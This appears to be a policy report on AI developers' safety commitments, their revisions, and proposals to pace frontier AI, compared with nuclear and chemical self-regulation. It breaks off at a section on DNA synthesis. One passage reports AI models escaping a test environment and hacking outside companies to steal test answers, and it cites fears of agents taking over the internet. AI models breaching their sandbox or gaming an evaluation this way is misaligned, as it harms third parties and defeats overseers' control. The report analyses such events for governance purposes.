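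The two assessments agree on the top two companies but disagree further down. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, while the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead. Neither assessment is an audit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because no standard external audit exists.

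### Promises with a number or a date

Three well-known promises were specific enough for outsiders to check, at least in principle.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to make superintelligence do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. It said it would give this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years. Both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it, saying it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

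The pledge is harder to judge because OpenAI set a four-year total and no yearly amount. It could have provided little computing power in the first year and still have kept its promise by mid-2027. But OpenAI dissolved the team that was to use the computing power and published no figures for what replaced it, so outsiders had no way to check. On the available evidence, OpenAI probably broke its promise.

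Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for significant new models. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, when members of the public were already using the model, and a fuller one at the end of April. The promise does little to inform a model's first users if a company can postpone the report by calling the release experimental.

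xAI wrote in its draft framework of 10 February 2025 that it planned to release an updated version within three months. It published the update on 20 August, more than three months late. In between, it released a new model, Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft had contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the August version no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share its test results, and published one only in August. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, looked for any public explanation of xAI's four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026 and found none. In the latest of them, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a standard test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

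### Promises to stop

The most important changes concern what a company will do if its model is too dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI listed the change in its change log and said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce any adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

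These conditions narrow the clause, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. If several developers adopt similar clauses, their safeguards will depend partly on the least careful among them, because one careless release could lead the others to loosen their rules, even though none of them wanted to go first.

According to Zhu, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", according to its change log. Meta still requires evidence that the mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level.

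Anthropic's framework changed most, in two steps. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety procedures. In October 2024 it softened this commitment. If it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and its chief executive could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found that Anthropic's own account of the revision did not identify this change. The company kept a narrower promise that if a model needed stronger security, it would pause training on any model as capable until that security was in place.

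Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, removed that promise too. Anthropic now says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. In terms of the assurance game, Anthropic used to promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, and now promises to hold back if they also hold back or if it is far enough ahead.

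Anthropic argued for the change by saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons: tests had turned out too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited security against the most capable state attackers, which the research organisation RAND had found is "currently not possible".

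*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, also says that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, and the company changed its rules before they forced it to pause. But the allowance for revision also means that the original promise gave rivals and the public less assurance than many of them thought. A company is most likely to want to revise a promise to stop when stopping would harm its interests.

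Anthropic replaced some of the commitments it removed with disclosure requirements. It now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and grade its progress towards public safety goals. Outsiders may learn more this way than they did under the old framework, but these requirements do not commit Anthropic to stop, however serious the risks it reports.

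The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. METR had earlier found that the frameworks of these four companies and two others contained conditions for halting both development and deployment.

Zhu's study suggests this is part of a wider pattern. It traced individual commitments across 12 framework revisions by seven companies. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework falls to just under half. A simple count can't show whether a new reporting duty makes up for a lost promise to pause. Language models also did much of the coding, under rules that Zhu wrote, so the exact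 percentages deserve some caution.

Readers who relied on the companies' own accounts would have missed many of these changes. For eight revisions that came with an account, 64 per cent of the changes could not be fully identified from it, and 30 per cent were not mentioned even as a general topic. OpenAI's earlier framework, for instance, committed the company to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The 2025 version left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its change log mentioned this. Zhu does not conclude that companies hid changes deliberately, since staff may describe only the parts of a revision they worked on. Anthropic is the only company that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision since 2024.

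### Promises kept and models held back

Companies have also acted on their frameworks. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it put the protections in place. They included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop these protections and that the burden on the company was reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. The handling of Claude Opus 4 is probably the clearest case of a framework working as intended, though Anthropic had to add safeguards to a product rather than give one up.

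There are fewer public examples of companies delaying or withholding a model. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model in August. Altman had attributed an earlier delay to an unexpected research result, so it is hard to know how much of the wait was due to safety.

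Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first. A company gives up revenue when it restricts its most capable model, and Anthropic published its reasons and test results, so this case comes closest to the standard of a checkable decision against commercial interest. But Anthropic's framework does not seem to have required the decision, because the thresholds in version 3.0 covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

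Commercial pressure can also weaken a promise that a company technically keeps. OpenAI had promised to test its models before release, and it did test GPT-4o in 2024. But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed the tests in one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

### Which promises companies kept most often

Companies have most reliably kept promises to describe their products, join a forum or publish a document, though eight of the 20 Seoul signatories failed to produce an adequate framework. They have done less well on promises that involved more work or exposure. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum showed evidence of testing their own models, but Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested for every danger named in the White House commitments. These were also the only companies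 for which there was evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Companies have done worst on promises to set aside a large share of computing power, or to stop even if rivals continued.

This order roughly follows how far each promise would set a company back in a race. Publishing a framework takes a few employees some weeks, whereas a company that pauses could lose its lead. Anthropic's new safeguards in 2025 fit this pattern, because Anthropic could add them and still release the model. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview does not fit, and suggests that a company may sometimes restrain itself when the danger is immediate and specific, even if no promise requires it.

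Companies may also be more likely to keep promises that outsiders can easily check, but the record can't confirm this because those promises also tend to be the easiest to keep. Mistral did not publish a framework and xAI missed its own deadline, even though outsiders could see both failures. Neither company faced a penalty for missing its deadline.

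## Can competing AI companies slow down together?

Companies have been least reliable about keeping promises that would let a rival get ahead. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, and in 2026 the heads of several competing companies publicly said they wanted something like this. Six months after the first proposal, Anthropic had modestly changed its own pace and OpenAI had paused training after a serious security incident, but no companies had announced an agreement to slow down together.

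### From a proposal to an accord

On 4 June, Anthropic proposed that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, according to the news site Quartz. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, wanted this option because they were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's Claude models were already writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase.

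Clark and Favaro wanted several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. They did not offer to pause alone, since that would change little except which company led the field. They admitted that a joint pause would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game would make the same offer, but Anthropic gives up nothing by making it until someone builds the means of verification.

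On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, and had already told law enforcement. One of the models had recently been released. OpenAI deactivated the other, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

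Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. The company has pledged to pause development at that threshold until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm that the incident crossed it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company paused because its framework required it or because its chief executive was alarmed.

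A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the press reported at the time. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted to be able to slow down later but did not want a pause.

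John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This could matter in an assurance game, because a chief executive who learns that a rival's senior scientists have the same fear has some reason to trust the rival more. But most of the signatories don't decide when their companies train a model.

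Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. He also feared that a group of AI agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to study, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

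His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would let outside safety assessors, such as METR's staff, work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult.
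3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, taking into account how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators were the only measure any company committed to, and only Anthropic did so, promising to accept them whether or not its rivals did. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. The promise could still be useful to rivals, because restraint in a repeated game depends on catching cheating quickly, and an evaluator inside a company should notice a secret training run sooner than someone who reads its published reports.

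The heads of three rival developers endorsed the essay the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed an hour and a half later that the industry needed to pace the frontier. That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. The messages Berkowitz quoted set no limits or dates, and Berkowitz doubted whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

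On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino, the accord recommends four layers of control. A developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again. A committee of independent directors hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

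None of these layers limits how fast a company may move. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, but nothing in Mascellino's account requires giving the auditor the access an employee has, so a much lighter audit would probably satisfy the text. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while President Trump praised "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is correct, an auditor or board committee that heard such warnings directly might have made a difference, even without a limit on the company's speed.

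### What had companies done by December?

Anthropic did the most. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that embedded evaluators had begun work and that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will use the delay of at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if progress is too slow. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to block misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

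Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants US law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

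Amodei called the pretraining delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, based on internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic halted all progress for six weeks, it would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

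The delay comes close to the standard of a checkable decision against commercial interest, but outsiders cannot easily check it and its cost is unclear. They can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts a training run, so unless the evaluators report on the delay, the public has only Amodei's word for it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have treated the six-week delay as a serious loss.

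Anthropic's earlier restraint had also been temporary. According to a timeline by The Next Web, within six months the company withheld its most powerful model, called for a coordinated slowdown, then released the model anyway and filed to go public.

OpenAI's clearest step was to pause training after the July incident, although Altman's remarks, as reported, do not show how long it lasted. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market debut until the company could "make confident safety decisions". This spares it some pressure from shareholders, but Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. The company also kept launching products, and on the day its president signed the accord, it introduced a range of them meant to make AI more capable and independent.

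Google, Meta and SpaceX seem to have announced no comparable delay. Google and Meta employees signed the July statement, and all three companies joined the accord. But on 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement, the process Anthropic had begun to limit, for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models.

The US government caused some of the longest interruptions of 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models and may have done little to slow research on the next ones, but they show that a government can make competing companies accept limits that neither would choose alone.

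### How much would pacing slow AI?

Supporters of pacing define it in different ways. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability appears. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. By his definition, a developer that became much quicker at safety work might hardly need to slow down.

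*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three methods for slowing AI development. Input limits restrict the resources for development, especially computing power. Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before it continues. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. Leicht thinks lasting restraint would combine the three in sequence.

Input limits are popular because computing power is easy to measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. If a rule capped the first share at 15 per cent, the company could use the freed chips to serve more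 customers or do safety research. It would keep earning money from equipment that would stand idle in a complete shutdown. Leicht warns that input limits seem fairly easy to game. A company might, for example, classify an experiment on a new model as customer service.

Safety gates make the delay depend on how dangerous a model is, so a developer with a harmless model need not wait. But someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to keep those decisions from being disputed. Anthropic had already run into this problem with its own framework.

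A waiting period is a speed limit that takes much less judgement to check, because an evaluator has to establish only when the company finished training a model and when it first used the model for research. The wait also matters more as AI speeds up development. A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month cycle between model generations by at most 8 per cent, but if AI shortens the cycle to one month, the same wait lengthens it by up to 47 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

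Lifland, Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours a much greater slowdown than Amodei does. They have estimated what several of these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later | Under way at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Experiment at Anthropic | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
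| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed for US law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capability research | Proposed by Larsen and Dean | About a year until AI progress accelerates explosively |

These estimates are rough. The ones for waiting periods are the middle of a wide range and assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also thinks the model's estimate for the effect of the pretraining delay is slightly too low. That effect is small, probably because the company's other research continues. Even so, the steps Anthropic had adopted would together add about a month, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two.

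Leicht thinks governments will probably try to control the pace of AI development soon, whether or not anyone has worked out how. If they have no careful method ready, he expects them to use blunt measures, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. He also warns that embedded evaluators may struggle to judge what is happening once AI systems are quickly building their successors. A limit that companies introduce before then would give the evaluators more time to learn.

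### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

AI companies that agree to slow down together might break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, because competitors who all produce less can usually charge more. Felstead argues that a court might condemn a joint pause without asking whether it made anyone safer, because it is an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

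The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. If each company separately hired the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

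Firm commitments, a duty to notify others, verification and penalties for cheating would all help to make a pact trustworthy, but they would also help to prove in court that the companies had made an agreement. Companies therefore have a legal reason to act separately, as Anthropic did in November, even though acting separately gives each of them the least assurance about its rivals.

Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies.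 But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm.

Nine days after the chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming people who pay for their services. No court seems to have ruled on the claim by early December. The outcome will probably depend on whether the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, and public support for the same idea from several executives may not count as one. Even an unsuccessful suit could make companies more reluctant to discuss a limit with one another.

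The government could reduce this risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, had already opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that the agencies explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. A law requiring every developer to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

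*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. A broad exemption would let companies set the limit on AI development, and they might choose one that protected their profits and did little for safety. The government would set the limit if it were a legal requirement.

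### Is pacing self-serving, unnecessary or too weak?

Some critics suspect that Amodei wants to restrain his competitors more than himself. The night the September essay came out, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to turn regulation to their advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market.

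Anthropic has since done part of what Sacks demanded. But his test would not reliably show bad faith, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down could still have good reason not to go first. The design of a rule is better evidence of whom it favours. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would mainly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. Costly tests before release could burden small developers more, so the suspicion of bad faith is more plausible for that kind of rule. Sacks and others also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

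Another objection is that companies can avoid the danger without agreeing to slow down. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move more of its computing power from research to running models for users. Cynics might expect this from Meta, Leicht adds, because he considers the company better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Sacks, who is sceptical about recursive self-improvement, has similarly argued for spending more on good products and less on a process that might become uncontrollable. If every company found this shift more profitable, progress would slow without a pact. But any company could move its computing power back to research as soon as a rival pulled ahead. Larsen and Dean would make the shift a rule and have an auditor check that companies followed it.

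The AI Futures Project objects that Amodei's plan is far too weak. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

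They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If a year or two of extra research is enough, as Amodei hopes, a longer waiting period and a cap on computing power might achieve most of what he wants. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no purely American measure would be enough. He still supports the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise a method it may later need for longer.

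Amodei also believes that a careful company can improve its rivals by example, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that this works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz thinks the safety gains don't justify this, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

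The writer Dave Karpf doubts that the industry should set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race. In a summary of that argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

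Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, which would meet part of this objection. Without such a law, evaluators with access to a company can still give the public information it would otherwise lack, as METR did with its estimate of Anthropic's speed. But if an evaluator finds that Anthropic has broken a commitment, the company itself decides whether to slow down.

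## When has an industry policed itself?

Some industries didn't wait for a new law and tried to give their own checks more force than Anthropic's embedded evaluators have. American nuclear operators did this after an accident threatened all of them, and chemical companies tried it after a far deadlier accident. Companies that make DNA to order started before any disaster.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

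In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. A presidential commission urged the utilities to go beyond the government's rules by writing and enforcing higher standards of their own. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. INPO's standards were higher than the legal minimum set by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also studied faults at individual plants and warned other operators that might have the same problem.

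INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that they listened because Three Mile Island had convinced them that another accident anywhere could turn the country against every reactor, including those at the best-run companies. INPO's inspection teams included staff on loan from other utilities, and it gave each plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5, which was kept from the public. Once a year, INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each company's results, so executives whose plants had done badly had to face the peers whose companies they were putting at risk.

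INPO also sent its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsored. The insurer required its customers to belong to INPO and came to charge lower premiums to plants with better grades, so leaving INPO would have been expensive.

Peer pressure sometimes failed. According to Rees, managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had resisted INPO's criticism for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president later condemned the company's management in a letter to its board, and the company's two top executives soon left. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and adds that INPO twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC.

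The NRC kept inspecting plants itself. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in the early 1980s the NRC had cut one type of management inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. INPO's officials argued that publishing their evaluations would make plant staff less candid. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a warning because INPO had already sent the industry a private one, so the public may not have known about possible safety problems that the utilities knew about.

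Safety improved greatly over the following decades. In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by then. Its workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

INPO's contribution to this is hard to isolate because every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, and utilities had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, which seems plausible given how widely it spread the lessons from each plant's mistakes. But INPO could miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way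 through the lid of the reactor vessel over a period of years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies then found that they, too, could suffer for one another's accidents. King and Lenox report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified its own version in 1989 and required every member to take part.

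Members agreed to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, for areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required certain programmes and staff, but not specific results. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the grades, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

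King and Lenox tested whether gentle pressure was enough. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility on how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and part of the industry.

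Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and sector. They also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement. They were more confident that it had not sped it up. Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

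The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could report real progress every year while falling behind the companies that had never joined. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures that are hard to interpret for this reason. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), for example, reports a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but the figure covers members only.

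King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. Any company that joined could share the group's good name, and outsiders had trouble telling which members were doing the work. The worst polluters had the most to gain from this. King and Lenox also point out that the industry had organised to protect its reputation rather than the environment. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, but a chemical company can repair its reputation either by polluting less or by persuading people to think better of it.

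A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for differences between firms that chose to join and those that did not. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

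The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. They estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Another statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of about 0.7 accidents. Companies may have put more effort into preventing accidents because an explosion hurts the company that causes it and can make the news, whereas a modest rise in emissions may appear only in a government database.

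From 2005, Responsible Care required certification by outside auditors, as many critics had wanted, but this seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. A likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system and not its results, so a company can document its procedures perfectly and emit as much as before. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", but certification brought in outside auditors without adding much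 of a penalty.

### Companies that make DNA to order

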